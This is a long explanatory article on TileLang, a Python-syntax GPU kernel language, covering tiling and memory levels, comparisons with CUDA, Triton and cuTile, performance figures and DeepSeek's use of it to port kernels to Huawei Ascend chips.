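# TileLang: the kernel language DeepSeek uses on Nvidia and Chinese AI chips

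## What is TileLang, and what problem was it built to solve?

TileLang is an open-source programming language for writing kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic of an AI model on a graphics processor (GPU) or a similar chip. It uses Python syntax, and its compiler turns a few dozen lines into low-level code for a particular chip. Researchers at Peking University developed it with colleagues at Microsoft Research and Imperial College London and released it in January 2025. Eight months later, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek began publishing kernels written in it, and TileLang now often comes up in discussions of whether Chinese developers can do without Nvidia's software.

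### Kernels and the speed of a chip

An AI model runs on a chip as a long series of small programs called kernels. Each kernel performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices or normalising a vector. Chinese sources usually call a kernel an "operator". The most common computationally heavy operation is general matrix multiplication (GEMM), so an inefficient GEMM kernel wastes a lot of computing time.

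*Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (Yadav, Zhao and Kumar, 2026) compares several kernels that multiply two 4096-by-4096 matrices on a single Nvidia H100. The slowest ran at 6.3 trillion arithmetic operations a second (6.3 TFLOP/s) and the fastest at 533.4 trillion. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, so the slowest kernel needs about 22 milliseconds and the fastest about a quarter of a millisecond.

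Some of that factor of 85 comes from Tensor Cores, circuits on Nvidia's chips that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. The slowest kernel did not use them, but another kernel did and still reached only 113.7 TFLOP/s, about a fifth of the best. Yadav and colleagues did not profile the kernels to find out what slowed them down. The usual cause is that the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives from memory.

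### Three levels of memory, and why kernels work in tiles

An Nvidia GPU has many processors, and the H100 in that test has 132. Each processor runs many threads, which execute the same program in parallel. The programmer groups threads into blocks, and all the threads in a block run on the same processor.

A GPU can hold data at three levels. Global memory is large and slow, and sits outside the processors. That H100 has 94 GB of it. Shared memory is on the chip and much faster, but the threads in a block share at most 228 KB of it. Registers are faster still. According to Modular's *GPU memory*, a reference page from a maker of AI programming tools, each processor on an H100 has 256 KB of registers, divided among all the threads running there. The more registers each thread uses, the fewer threads fit.

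Matrix multiplication strains this arrangement because it uses each number many times. Each entry of the result combines a whole row of the first matrix with a whole column of the second, so in the 4096-by-4096 case each input number is used in 4096 entries. A kernel that read from global memory for every use would fetch each number 4096 times.

The solution is to cut the matrices into tiles, rectangular blocks small enough for on-chip memory. For example, one block of threads might compute a 128-by-128 tile of the result. It copies a 128-by-32 tile of the first matrix and a 32-by-128 tile of the second into shared memory, multiplies them, adds the product to a running total in registers, and moves on to the next pair. Each input tile takes 8 KB in 16-bit numbers, and the running total takes 64 KB in 32-bit numbers. Threads now read each input number from global memory 32 times (4096 divided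 by 128) instead of 4096.

Hardware caches reduce the penalty for not tiling, but tiling still gives a measurable gain. In an example from NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide*, a simple matrix multiplication kernel reached an effective bandwidth of 119.9 GB/s on the V100, an older chip. Copying a tile of one matrix into shared memory raised that to 144.4 GB/s, and doing the same for the other matrix raised it to 195.5 GB/s. NVIDIA attributes the improvement to avoiding redundant transfers from global memory.

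The position of each number in shared memory also affects a kernel's speed. The hardware divides shared memory into 32 banks, which it can read at the same time. If several threads request different addresses in the same bank, it handles the requests one after another. The programmer therefore has to decide which tile to load, where to place each of its elements, and which thread reads each one, and much of the difficulty of writing kernels is in those details.

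### Hand-written CUDA, vendor libraries and Triton

The most direct way to manage all this is to write the kernel by hand in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its own chips, which includes a language based on C++, compilers and libraries. The programmer controls what each thread does, what sits in shared memory and when threads wait for one another. This control requires a lot of code. In tests by Yadav and colleagues, a plain GEMM kernel that used the Tensor Cores took 123 lines. FlashAttention-2, a widely used kernel for attention (the step in which a model relates each word of a text to the others), takes thousands. Hand-tuned kernels can also lose performance on a different generation of chip, by 20 to 50 percent in earlier studies cited by Yadav and colleagues, and sometimes by far more. *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100*, a programmer's worklog, starts with an algorithm designed for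 the older A6000. On an H100, that algorithm reaches 4 percent of the speed of Nvidia's own library. After a redesign for the new chip, the kernel ran 7 percent faster than the library.

That library is cuBLAS. Most developers call it with one line instead of writing their own GEMM kernel, and Nvidia does the tuning. On the H100, none of the alternatives that Yadav and colleagues tried beat it. But cuBLAS is closed-source and offers a fixed set of operations, while AI researchers keep inventing new ones. *TileBench* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists some that call for custom kernels: variants of attention, conversions between number formats, and the step in mixture-of-experts models that routes each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks.

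Many of these are fused kernels, which combine several operations without writing intermediate results back to global memory. Fusion can matter more than any other optimisation. For attention over a text of 4096 tokens (words or parts of words), Yadav and colleagues measured 16.6 TFLOP/s on the H100 with separate kernels and 262 TFLOP/s with FlashAttention-2, which is fused.

Triton, an open-source language developed at OpenAI, made custom kernels much easier to write. The programmer describes in Python what one block does to whole tiles, and chooses the tile sizes. The compiler then assigns the work to threads, decides what to keep in which memory and selects the Tensor Core instructions. Yadav and colleagues ran the same Triton code on three Nvidia GPUs without adapting it to any of them, and it reached between 62 and 101 percent of cuBLAS's speed. Their GEMM results on the H100 show what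 each method costs and yields:

| Method | Lines of kernel code | TFLOP/s, 4096 × 4096 | TFLOP/s, 8192 × 8192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA without Tensor Cores | 32 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| CUDA with Tensor Cores | 123 | 113.7 | 132.9 |
| Triton | 53 | 525.0 | 384.8 |
| cuBLAS | 1 | 533.4 | 508.6 |

The two CUDA rows are baselines, well short of what an expert can achieve, as the worklog's 107 percent of cuBLAS shows. The table compares the performance that modest effort yields, and Triton is far ahead by that measure.

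### The gap TileLang's authors saw

Triton keeps kernel programming simple by taking decisions away from the programmer, and the case for TileLang starts from that loss of control. In *TileLang*, the paper that introduced the language, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) identify four decisions that make a kernel fast: how to assign parts of each tile to threads, how to lay the tile out in memory, which of the hardware's special instructions to use, and how to overlap loading new tiles with computation on the current ones. Triton's compiler handles thread behaviour and memory layout automatically and hides them from the programmer. The programmer can set the number of loading stages but can't define an entirely custom pipeline.

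Wang and colleagues' main example is multiplication with quantised weights. To save memory, developers often store a model's weights in 4 bits or fewer but do the arithmetic in 16 bits, so the kernel has to unpack the weights before it can multiply. Doing that quickly takes hand-picked machine instructions and a data layout matched to the hardware. The researchers found it cumbersome to add either to a Triton kernel. An expert who hit this limit had to write the whole kernel by hand in CUDA, including the parts that Triton handled well.

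This criticism of Triton comes from a rival, and it matters little for ordinary work. At the smaller size in the table, Triton is within 2 percent of cuBLAS, so an expert has almost nothing to gain from more control. At the larger size it is about a quarter slower, and on Nvidia's newer B200 it reached only 62 to 70 percent of cuBLAS's performance. More control is useful in cases like those, and in unusual fused operations for which no library kernel exists. The two languages do differ in kind. Cui and colleagues left TileLang out of a benchmark of Triton and cuTile, a tile language that Nvidia introduced in late 2025, because TileLang exposes low-level scheduling and layouts, so the comparison would not have been like for like.

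TVM, an older open-source compiler for machine-learning models, has the opposite balance. It separates the computation from the schedule, which is the plan for carrying out the computation on the chip. Users control the schedule but have to write it themselves, and Wang and colleagues describe such schedules as hard to write and understand. TileLang is meant to fall between the two. The programmer states which tiles exist, which level of memory holds each one, how they move and what operations apply to them. The compiler fills in the rest of the schedule, and an expert can override it at any point.

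TVM also supplies much of TileLang's compiler, which translates the Python source into TVM's internal representation, optimises it there, and generates code for the target chip. On Nvidia's chips, TileLang is a layer on top of CUDA. The compiler generates CUDA C++, and the version in the 2025 paper relied by default on CUTLASS, Nvidia's library of matrix-multiplication templates.

### CUDA lock-in

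CUDA lock-in is the difficulty of switching away from Nvidia that comes from having software written for CUDA. It is separate from the quality and availability of Nvidia's chips.

Switching away from Nvidia's chips takes work because Nvidia's compilers produce code only for those chips, and because a well-tuned CUDA kernel depends on details of the hardware, such as the number of memory banks and the shapes that a Tensor Core instruction accepts. A company that wants to switch has to rewrite its custom kernels, tune them again and check that they still give the right results. It also has to replace every call to cuBLAS, whose source code it cannot see. Developers have to do more of this work themselves if their model uses unusual operations.

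US export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to Nvidia's chips. The main domestic alternative is Huawei's Ascend line of AI accelerators, also called NPUs (neural processing units). Ascend has its own software platform, CANN, which is the counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, and its own low-level kernel language, Ascend C.

A shared language could make it easier to move between the two. If its compiler had a backend (the part that produces code for one family of chips) for each of them, programmers could in principle keep one version of a kernel. In their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues focused instead on control and speed, and they ran their experiments on Nvidia and AMD GPUs. They mentioned NPUs only near the end, among the hardware they hoped to support later.

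### Who made it

Lei Wang, Yu Cheng and a contributor with the username nox-410 did most of the work on the first version of TileLang, according to *Tile Language*, the project's introductory page. Zhi Yang, a professor at Peking University, supervised them. Part of the work took place during an internship at Microsoft Research, where Lingxiao Ma, Yuqing Xia, Jilong Xue and Fan Yang advised. Lei Wang and several of these colleagues had already published Ladder, a system for running models in low-precision number formats, in 2024, which may explain why they emphasise quantised weights so much in their case against Triton.

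The code repository dates from 3 October 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The team made it public on 20 January 2025 and released version 0.1.0 on 12 February. The first paper came out in April 2025, with eleven authors from Peking University, Microsoft Research and Imperial College London. A second paper under the same main title, *TileLang* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), was an oral presentation at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. It adds two features for programmers who do not want to specify every detail. The compiler can work out a full tile configuration from partial annotations, which is called tile inference, or suggest efficient configurations for the target chip, which is called tile recommendation.

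DeepSeek did not invent TileLang, though press reports often say it did. No author of the 2025 paper lists DeepSeek as an affiliation, and the language had been public for eight months when DeepSeek released its first TileLang kernels with the V3.2-Exp model. AMD, in a tutorial on writing attention kernels in TileLang, also describes DeepSeek as a user of the language. The first public link between the two came in March 2025, when TileLang's developers published their own kernel for multi-head latent attention, the form of attention in DeepSeek's models.

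## How does a TileLang program work, and how does it compare with CUDA and Triton?

The TileLang project introduces its language with a short kernel that multiplies two matrices, A and B, and replaces any negative numbers in the result C with zero (an operation called ReLU). This is the core of that kernel for 1024-by-1024 matrices, with the sizes written in as numbers:

```python
with T.Kernel(8, 8, threads=128) as (bx, by):
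    A_tile = T.alloc_shared((128, 32), T.float16)
    B_tile = T.alloc_shared((32, 128), T.float16)
    total = T.alloc_fragment((128, 128), T.float32)
    T.clear(total)
    for k in T.Pipelined(32, num_stages=3):
        T.copy(A[by * 128, k * 32], A_tile)
        T.copy(B[k * 32, bx * 128], B_tile)
        T.gemm(A_tile, B_tile, total)
    for i, j in T.Parallel(128, 128):
        total[i, j] = T.max(total[i, j], 0)
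    T.copy(total, C[by * 128, bx * 128])
```

`T.Kernel` launches an 8-by-8 grid of blocks with 128 threads per block. Each block computes one 128-by-128 tile of C, and `bx` and `by` give the block's column and row in the grid.

`T.alloc_shared` reserves shared memory for one tile of A and one of B. `T.alloc_fragment` reserves registers for the running totals. This tile of totals, called a fragment, is divided among the threads of a block. It has 16,384 entries, so each thread holds 128.

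The loop runs 32 times because each step covers 32 of the 1024 columns of A. In each step, `T.copy` copies one tile of each matrix from global memory into shared memory. Each tile takes 8 KiB (8 times 1024 bytes), so a step loads 16 KiB. `T.gemm` then multiplies the two tiles and adds the product to the totals. After the loop, the `T.Parallel` lines apply ReLU while the totals are still in registers, and the last `T.copy` writes the finished tile to C. Fusing ReLU into the multiplication takes two lines and no extra access to global memory.

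The multiplication takes 1024 × 1024 × 1024 multiply-and-add operations, each with two 2-byte inputs. A kernel that fetched every input from global memory each time would read 4 GiB. With tiles, each of the 64 blocks loads 16 KiB in each of 32 steps, for a total of 32 MiB, or 1/128 as much.

But larger tiles can leave processors idle. An H100 has 132 processors, so 64 blocks would use fewer than half of them. Tiles of 64 by 64 would give 256 blocks, but the kernel would read 64 MiB.

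### What the compiler works out

The program describes only the tiles and what happens to them, which Wang and colleagues call the dataflow. The compiler works out most of the scheduling, such as which thread copies which number, and it starts with layouts.

A layout is a function from an element's indices to its address. If a 128-by-32 tile is stored in shared memory row by row, the element in row i and column k has the address 32i + k. This layout can be slow because each row takes 64 bytes, while the 32 memory banks together are 128 bytes wide. If 32 threads read the same column in 32 successive rows, all their requests go to two banks, and the hardware needs 16 rounds to serve them. TileLang therefore gives the inputs of `T.gemm` a "swizzled" layout, which changes the order of elements from row to row so that a column spreads over more banks. Programmers can supply a different layout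 with `T.annotate_layout`.

For a fragment, the function gives the thread that holds each element and the element's position among that thread's registers. Tensor Core instructions determine much of this arrangement. TileLang starts from the layout that one instruction requires and repeats it across the tile and across groups of threads. In the generated CUDA code, the 128-by-128 fragment becomes a private array of 128 numbers in each thread.

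Several operations often use the same tile, so the compiler can't choose a layout for each operation independently. In a process called layout inference, it starts with the operations that have the strictest requirements, works out every layout that follows from them, and then moves on to more flexible operations.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a kernel that multiplies two matrices and then adds a bias, D, with one value for each row of the result. The result is a 4-by-4 matrix spread over eight threads. Matrix multiplication has the strictest layout requirements, so the compiler sets its layout first, giving each thread two entries. Each row is then split between two threads, which both need that row's bias value. The compiler therefore stores each value of D twice, once for each thread, although the programmer writes only the addition.

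The compiler also arranges software pipelining, loading the next tiles while the kernel computes on the current ones. With `num_stages=3`, shared memory holds up to three pairs of input tiles, which take 48 KiB in total. The compiler identifies which statements load data and which compute, and inserts the necessary waits.

The compiler generates different code for different chips. On Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, threads start a copy and keep computing while it runs. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, has a separate unit for moving tiles, the Tensor Memory Accelerator. For Hopper, the compiler splits each block's threads into producers, which start the transfers, and consumers, which do the arithmetic. It adds barriers so that consumers wait for a tile to arrive and producers don't overwrite one that is still in use.

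This split, known as warp specialisation, is hard to write by hand. *Tawa* (Chen, Gaburov and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a rival compiler built on Triton, notes that even a basic GEMM kernel of this kind often takes more than a thousand lines. Switching on the compiler's automatic version raised the speed of one large matrix multiplication on an H100 from 104 to 393 TFLOP/s with the same tile sizes.

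The same split works less well on AMD's chips. In *HipKittens*, Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues (2025) found that it reached only about 80 percent of the best GEMM speed on AMD's MI355X. AMD's hardware gives every thread a fixed share of registers, so producers occupy registers that the arithmetic could use. Hu and colleagues concluded that tiles carry over well from Nvidia to AMD, but the algorithms that implement them need rethinking. A portable kernel language therefore needs a compiler that schedules differently for each chip.

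The programmer still has to choose tile sizes, and tile recommendation, one of the additions in the 2026 paper, helps with that. According to a third-party summary of the paper by Wang and colleagues, the compiler estimates the running time of each candidate configuration as

$$\text{time} = \max_{i,j}\left(\frac{\text{data moved}_i}{\text{bandwidth}_i},\ \frac{\text{operations}_j}{\text{speed}_j}\right) + \text{fixed overhead}$$

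where i runs over the levels of memory and j over the types of arithmetic unit. The slowest part determines the estimate. The compiler ranks the candidates without running them, and the programmer can accept a suggestion or override it. Tile inference then derives the remaining layouts, pipeline and instructions. The formula assumes that loading and computing overlap perfectly, so the ranking can be wrong for kernels in which they don't.

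### Who decides what

The three languages differ mainly in how they divide decisions between the programmer and the compiler:

| Decision | CUDA | Triton | TileLang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which memory holds a tile | Programmer | Compiler | Programmer |
| Which thread handles which element | Programmer | Compiler | Compiler, unless the programmer overrides it |
| How loading overlaps with computing | Programmer | Compiler; programmer sets the number of stages | Compiler; programmer sets the number of stages and can specify the order |
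| Which hardware instructions to use | Programmer | Compiler | Compiler or vendor library; programmer can insert specific instructions |

A Triton version of the example would have a similar loop, but no equivalent of `T.alloc_shared` or `T.alloc_fragment`. A TileLang programmer has to understand the chip's memory well enough to use these functions. In return, the programmer can, for example, keep a particular tile in registers through several fused operations without relying on the compiler to arrange it.

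The gap between Triton and TileLang has narrowed since TileLang's release. Chen and colleagues contributed their automatic warp specialisation to Triton. It works on existing kernels without changes, whereas TileLang requires the programmer to mark the pipelined loop and write the copies explicitly. Triton's developers also offer Gluon, a lower-level language that exposes layouts.

Nvidia has its own competitor, cuTile, which resembles Triton more than TileLang because it hides registers and shared memory from the programmer. (It is separate from CuTe, a component of Nvidia's CUTLASS library.) Yadav and colleagues wrote a cuTile GEMM kernel in only 22 lines, and it reached 52 to 79 percent of cuBLAS's speed on the B200 and RTX PRO 6000, two GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Their cuTile attention kernel was 2.5 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 on the B200 but only about half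 as fast as FlashAttention-2 on the RTX PRO 6000. The version they tested, 1.1.0, didn't run on Hopper.

### How fast are TileLang kernels?

Most of the published measurements come from TileLang's developers. In their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues compared GEMM kernels with Triton and with the chip makers' own libraries, cuBLAS on Nvidia and rocBLAS on AMD. A figure above 1 means that TileLang was faster:

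| GPU | Speed relative to vendor library | Speed relative to Triton |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.04 | 1.25 |

Matching a vendor's library with a kernel this short is a good result, though the choice of matrices probably helped. The inner dimension K (the number of columns of A) is at least 8192 in all the shapes that Wang and colleagues list.

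Chen and colleagues tested a wider range on an H100, with K from 256 to 16,384. Their own compiler was on average 13 percent faster than Triton and 15 percent faster than TileLang, so Triton and TileLang were almost level. TileLang did best at large K, where it was faster than their compiler. With 8-bit numbers, their compiler beat TileLang by 22 percent and Triton by only 2 percent. For batches of smaller multiplications, it was up to 50 percent faster than TileLang.

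Chen and colleagues, who work at Cornell and Nvidia, had an interest in their own compiler doing well, but they tuned the tile sizes for every system. They tested a 2025 version of TileLang, and its developers have since added new automatic pipelines for Nvidia's chips.

Wang and colleagues reported that TileLang's attention kernels on the H100 ran at an average of 1.36 times the speed of FlashAttention-3, a hand-written kernel for Hopper. Much of this lead comes from short texts. Four of the five attention shapes they list have 1024 tokens or fewer, and FlashAttention-3 uses fixed tile sizes that work poorly on short texts. At around 8000 tokens, the two were close in speed. Chen and colleagues also found TileLang competitive on attention. With 16-bit numbers and texts of at least 4096 tokens, their compiler was at most 10 percent faster than TileLang and about 21 percent faster than Triton.

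TileLang's best-known result is a kernel of about 70 lines that runs DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention nearly as fast as expert code that took far more programming. The kernel is for decoding, the stage in which a model generates text. On an H100, it reached up to 98 percent of the speed of FlashMLA, DeepSeek's hand-written CUDA kernel. On AMD's MI300X, it reached 95 percent of the speed of AITER, AMD's hand-tuned library.

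Wang and colleagues also reported that the H100 kernel was 1076 times as fast as plain PyTorch, the standard Python framework for AI models. The ratio is that large mostly because the PyTorch version was so slow. If TileLang ran at 98 percent of FlashMLA's speed, FlashMLA would be about 1100 times as fast as the same PyTorch version. By comparison, Cui and colleagues found that Triton kernels were on average about twice as fast as PyTorch across 45 operations on a B200.

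The same caution applies to the claim of up to 7.65 times the speed of cuBLAS on an A100. In that test, TileLang multiplied 2-bit weights by 8-bit inputs, while cuBLAS used 16-bit numbers throughout. TileLang was on average 4 percent faster than Marlin, a hand-tuned kernel for 4-bit weights.

Wang and colleagues report in the abstract of their 2026 paper that TileLang runs at up to 5 times Triton's speed on the H100 and up to 6 times on AMD GPUs. Typical kernels gain much less. According to a third-party summary of the paper, TileLang's GEMM kernels run at 1.08 to 1.43 times Triton's speed on the H100, and its standard attention kernels at 1.08 to 1.58 times. Only latent attention gains much more, at 4 to 10.6 times Triton's speed. The upper figure is about double the abstract's maximum for the H100, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The gain also depends on the quality of the Triton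 latent-attention kernel, which reached only about 14 percent of the speed of hand-written CUDA.

A TileLang programmer can add custom layouts and scheduling, so a kernel's speed may depend as much on the programmer's skill as on the compiler. This affects any comparison between the two languages, and it is why Cui and colleagues left TileLang out of their benchmark.

Independent evidence about TileLang is scarcest for AMD GPUs. In November 2025, Hu and colleagues observed that TileLang, like Triton, could compile for AMD GPUs but had not produced a comprehensive set of fast kernels for them. The TileLang project now tests its code automatically on the MI300X, but not yet on the newer generation that includes the MI355X.

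Some developers outside the original team have built on TileLang. Alibaba Cloud's *FlashQLA*, for example, is an open-source library of TileLang kernels for the main type of attention layer in the company's recent Qwen models.

### Compile time, vendor libraries and bugs

TileLang's GEMM results are partly due to the chip makers' own code. The 2025 version of `T.gemm` used CUTLASS on Nvidia's chips, and AMD's Composable Kernel library and hand-written code on AMD's chips. The libraries choose suitable instructions for each shape and number format, which made it quicker to support new hardware.

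The libraries also take away some of the control that TileLang is meant to give programmers. The CuTe part of CUTLASS manages the movement of data from shared memory to registers internally, so the programmer can't change the layout during that step. Compilation is also slow. Wang and colleagues found that expanding C++ templates took about 90 percent of the compile time for the generated CUDA code. The project added a faster compilation route in June 2025. Programmers can also bypass the libraries and build `T.gemm` from individual hardware instructions, but someone then has to write that code for each type of chip.

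The compiler's automatic decisions can also be wrong. *Characterizing Real-World Bugs in Tile Programs for Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers 301 compiler bugs in eight frameworks, including TileLang, Triton and TVM. About 58 percent caused crashes, 36 percent gave incorrect results, and 6 percent made kernels hang or run inefficiently. Nearly half came from errors in handling number formats or operations, and about a fifth from errors in handling memory. These totals combine all eight frameworks, so they don't show how reliable TileLang is compared with Triton. The study also includes only bugs that developers had noticed and fixed, so it probably misses many silent errors.

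One of their TileLang examples is a kernel that hung on Hopper, where its threads were split into producers and consumers. The compiler had reduced the number of registers available to the producer threads, which normally need few, but in this kernel they also had to load and multiply scaling factors. A maintainer blamed the shortage of registers and suggested switching off the automatic adjustment. Chen and colleagues had criticised this part of TileLang because its compiler builds pipelines without formally guaranteeing that they are correct.

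Many bugs appear only when a matrix doesn't divide evenly into tiles. The 1024-by-1024 matrices in the example do, but with 1000-by-1000 matrices, the last row and column of tiles would be only 104 entries wide, and the compiler would have to stop threads from reading or writing beyond the edge. Rathnasuriya and colleagues recommend testing sizes just below, at and above a tile boundary, and comparing the results with a trusted implementation. TileLang's introductory example compares its result with PyTorch's, but only for the size that divides evenly.

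## What did DeepSeek use TileLang for, and how did its kernels reach Chinese chips?

DeepSeek has published TileLang kernels in three main releases: with the V3.2-Exp model in September 2025, with V4 in April 2026, and for Huawei's Ascend 950 in September 2026. It first presented TileLang as a language for readable research code. By the third release, it had an Ascend version of every TileLang kernel it used in training.

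### V3.2-Exp: research kernels alongside CUDA kernels

V3.2-Exp introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the computation needed to process long texts. A small component called the lightning indexer scores each earlier token, a top-k step picks the highest-scoring ones, and full attention runs only on those. A test in CANN's *NPU TileLang 使用指南*, a guide to using TileLang on Huawei's chips, selects 2048 tokens out of 32,768, or one in sixteen.

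Existing attention kernels don't suit this method because they load earlier tokens in order, tile by tile, while a sparse kernel has to gather rows from scattered positions before multiplying them. The top-k step is a selection problem and needs its own kernel.

DeepSeek published the kernels in both TileLang and CUDA. On the model's page, it recommends the TileLang versions for readability and research, and the CUDA versions for performance. The CUDA kernels for the indexer are in DeepSeek's DeepGEMM library, and those for sparse attention are in FlashMLA. According to FlashMLA's release notes, the sparse attention kernels run at up to 640 TFLOP/s when the model processes a prompt and 410 TFLOP/s when it generates text. In July 2026, the TileLang project made its top-k kernel for V3.2 about 1.9 times as fast by changing how the kernel accesses memory.

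Developers who served the model on Nvidia's chips followed DeepSeek's advice. vLLM (2025), the team behind a widely used framework for running models, built its support for the model on the CUDA kernels.

### Did TileLang enable day-zero support?

Some chipmakers had V3.2-Exp running on the day of its release, which the industry calls day-zero support. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek's new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* names Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon. The chipmakers' own code and announcements mostly indicate that they used languages other than TileLang, although DeepSeek released TileLang kernels the same day.

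Ascend-SACT's *DeepSeek-V3.2--Exp* includes a deployment recipe for Huawei's 910B chip in which users compile custom Ascend C kernels for the indexer and sparse attention from Huawei's CANN repository. SGLang, another serving framework, also bypassed TileLang on Huawei's chips. The launch command in LMSYS's *SGLang Day 0 Support for DeepSeek-V3.2 with Sparse Attention* (2025) selects a separate attention backend called "ascend".

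Huawei had TileLang kernels too. TileLang's first Ascend adapter came out on the day of the model's release, and the CANN guide explains how to run a sparse attention kernel written in TileLang. But that kernel is a sample, which users run on its own and check against a reference calculation. Huawei's developers also wrote the V3.2 operators in PyPTO, the company's own kernel framework, and published them in *pypto-gym*.

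Cambricon used Triton to adapt DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp quickly and wrote fast fused kernels in BANG C, its own low-level language, according to the company's announcement in Elecfans' *寒武纪成功适配DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp模型* (2025). The announcement doesn't mention TileLang, which still has no Cambricon backend. Hygon has a TileLang adapter today, but that doesn't show whether it used TileLang to run V3.2-Exp in 2025.

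TileLang's clearest contribution to day-zero support was on AMD's chips. SGLang's commands for AMD use TileLang attention kernels for reading the prompt, and either TileLang or AMD's AITER library for generating text. On Chinese chips, TileLang may have helped indirectly, because an engineer writing Ascend C or BANG C could use DeepSeek's short TileLang kernels as a specification without running them.

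### V4: fused kernels for training and production

DeepSeek relied on TileLang much more heavily for V4, released on 24 April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the architecture would have required hundreds of small PyTorch operators, but that DeepSeek's engineers replaced the vast majority of them with fused TileLang kernels, which they used in research, large-scale training and production.

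Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), a new part of V4, show why this was worthwhile. They carry several parallel streams of data between the model's layers and mix them with a small matrix. To keep training stable, the model normalises the matrix's columns and then its rows, 20 times over, so that every row and column adds up to 1. In plain PyTorch, each normalisation takes a sum and a division, so this loop alone would launch 80 kernels, each doing very little arithmetic. A fused kernel can run the whole loop in one launch and keep the matrix in registers.

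Much of the heaviest arithmetic stayed in CUDA. LMSYS (2026) lists the kernels that SGLang used to serve V4 on its first day: FlashMLA for attention, DeepGEMM for the mixture-of-experts layers, and TileLang for mHC. LMSYS's reinforcement learning software, however, used TileLang for attention as well.

DeepSeek was also running V4 code on Ascend by this time. On both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, it tested a method that overlaps communication between chips with computation in the mixture-of-experts layers. The method was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as unfused versions on general inference workloads. DeepSeek published only the CUDA implementation.

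#### What DeepSeek needed from the compiler

DeepSeek describes three compiler features that made TileLang suitable for production. The first reduces work on the host, the CPU that launches kernels on the accelerator. Before each launch, the host checks that the inputs have the right shapes, number formats and memory layouts. These checks can take tens or hundreds of microseconds in Python, and a small kernel may run in less time than that, which leaves the accelerator idle. Along with each kernel, TileLang now generates a compact launcher that does the same checks in less than a microsecond.

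The compiler also uses Z3, a program that proves or refutes logical statements, to reason about array indices. Suppose a thread could load four neighbouring numbers with one instruction, but only if the first address is a multiple of four. In a matrix with n columns, the address might be i × n + 4j. The compiler must then prove that i × n is always a multiple of four, although it may not know i or n until the kernel runs. Z3 can prove this if n is known to be a multiple of four. DeepSeek found that Z3 improved several optimisations, including the placement of barriers, and added only a few seconds to compilation. These proofs concern indices, so a kernel can still contain other errors.

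The last feature lets programmers match the results of a hand-written CUDA kernel bit for bit. This is difficult because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100 million + 1 − 100 million gives 0, but 100 million − 100 million + 1 gives 1. TileLang turns off fast approximations by default and follows the same simplification rules as Nvidia's compiler. Programmers can also fix the layout so that additions happen in the same order as in the CUDA kernel. If the results still differ, an engineer knows the cause is a real difference between the kernels, not harmless rounding. DeepSeek describes this guarantee only for comparisons with CUDA, not between Nvidia and Huawei chips.

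#### TileKernels and the ports of V4

Shortly before releasing V4, DeepSeek open-sourced *TileKernels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a library of dozens of TileLang kernels from its own training and inference systems. Among other tasks, the kernels handle mHC, convert between number formats and route tokens to experts.

The day V4 was released, the Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads announced that its TileLang adapter, TileLang-MUSA, supported the TileKernels library. According to GMT8 Press's *Moore Thread TileLang-MUSA Day-0 supports DeepSeek-V4 all new TileKernels* (2026), the adapter also covered more than 95 percent of TileLang's operator unit tests. These tests check that kernels give correct results but don't measure their speed, and TileKernels is only part of what V4 needs.

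Other companies again used a mixture of languages. Cambricon used Triton, BANG C and its own library of fused kernels, which included a version of mHC, according to BestHub's *Cambricon Achieves Day‑0 Native Support for DeepSeek‑V4, Uniting Two Chinese AI Leaders*. For Huawei's chips, *Tilelang-ascend* released V4 kernels on the same day, and *pypto-gym* has PyPTO versions of several V4 operators.

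### The Ascend 950 release

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released a set of software for the Ascend 950 that matches what it had already published for Nvidia's chips. Yang (杨, 2026), in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, relays the details of the announcement. Besides TileLang itself, the release has five components:

| Component | Purpose |
|---|---|
| DeepGEMM | Matrix multiplication |
| DeepEP | Communication between chips |
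| TileKernels | Vector arithmetic and data movement |
| FlashMLA | Sparse attention |
| DeepSelect | Selecting data, as in a top-k step |

DeepSeek said that most of the operators used to train V4 were written in TileLang, and that every TileLang operator it uses in training now has a high-performance Ascend version. It also said that the components came close to the hardware's limits in several key tests, but gave no figures in the announcement. The TileKernels documentation says something similar about most of its kernels, also without figures, but it includes a benchmark command that anyone with an Ascend 950 can run to measure them.

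DeepSeek later published figures for a complete service. On 1 December, it opened the production code that runs its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Faisal's *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (2026) reports that requests in a two-hour sample averaged about 98,000 input tokens, with a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first output token. These figures are good evidence that the software works under real traffic. They can't confirm the claim about hardware limits, because the wait also depends on scheduling and on how much earlier work the system can reuse when requests begin with the same text.

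### How to move a kernel to Ascend

Ascend chips have separate Cube cores for matrix multiplication and Vector cores for other arithmetic, whereas each processor on an Nvidia GPU handles both. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested an Ascend 950PR with 28 Cube cores, each grouped with two Vector cores.

The levels of memory therefore don't match exactly. tile-ai's *TileLang-Ascend*, the documentation for the adapter for Huawei's older A2 and A3 chips, gives these rough equivalents:

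| Nvidia GPU | Ascend A2 and A3 |
|---|---|
| Global memory | Global memory |
| Shared memory | L1 buffer (Cube core) and unified buffer (Vector core) |
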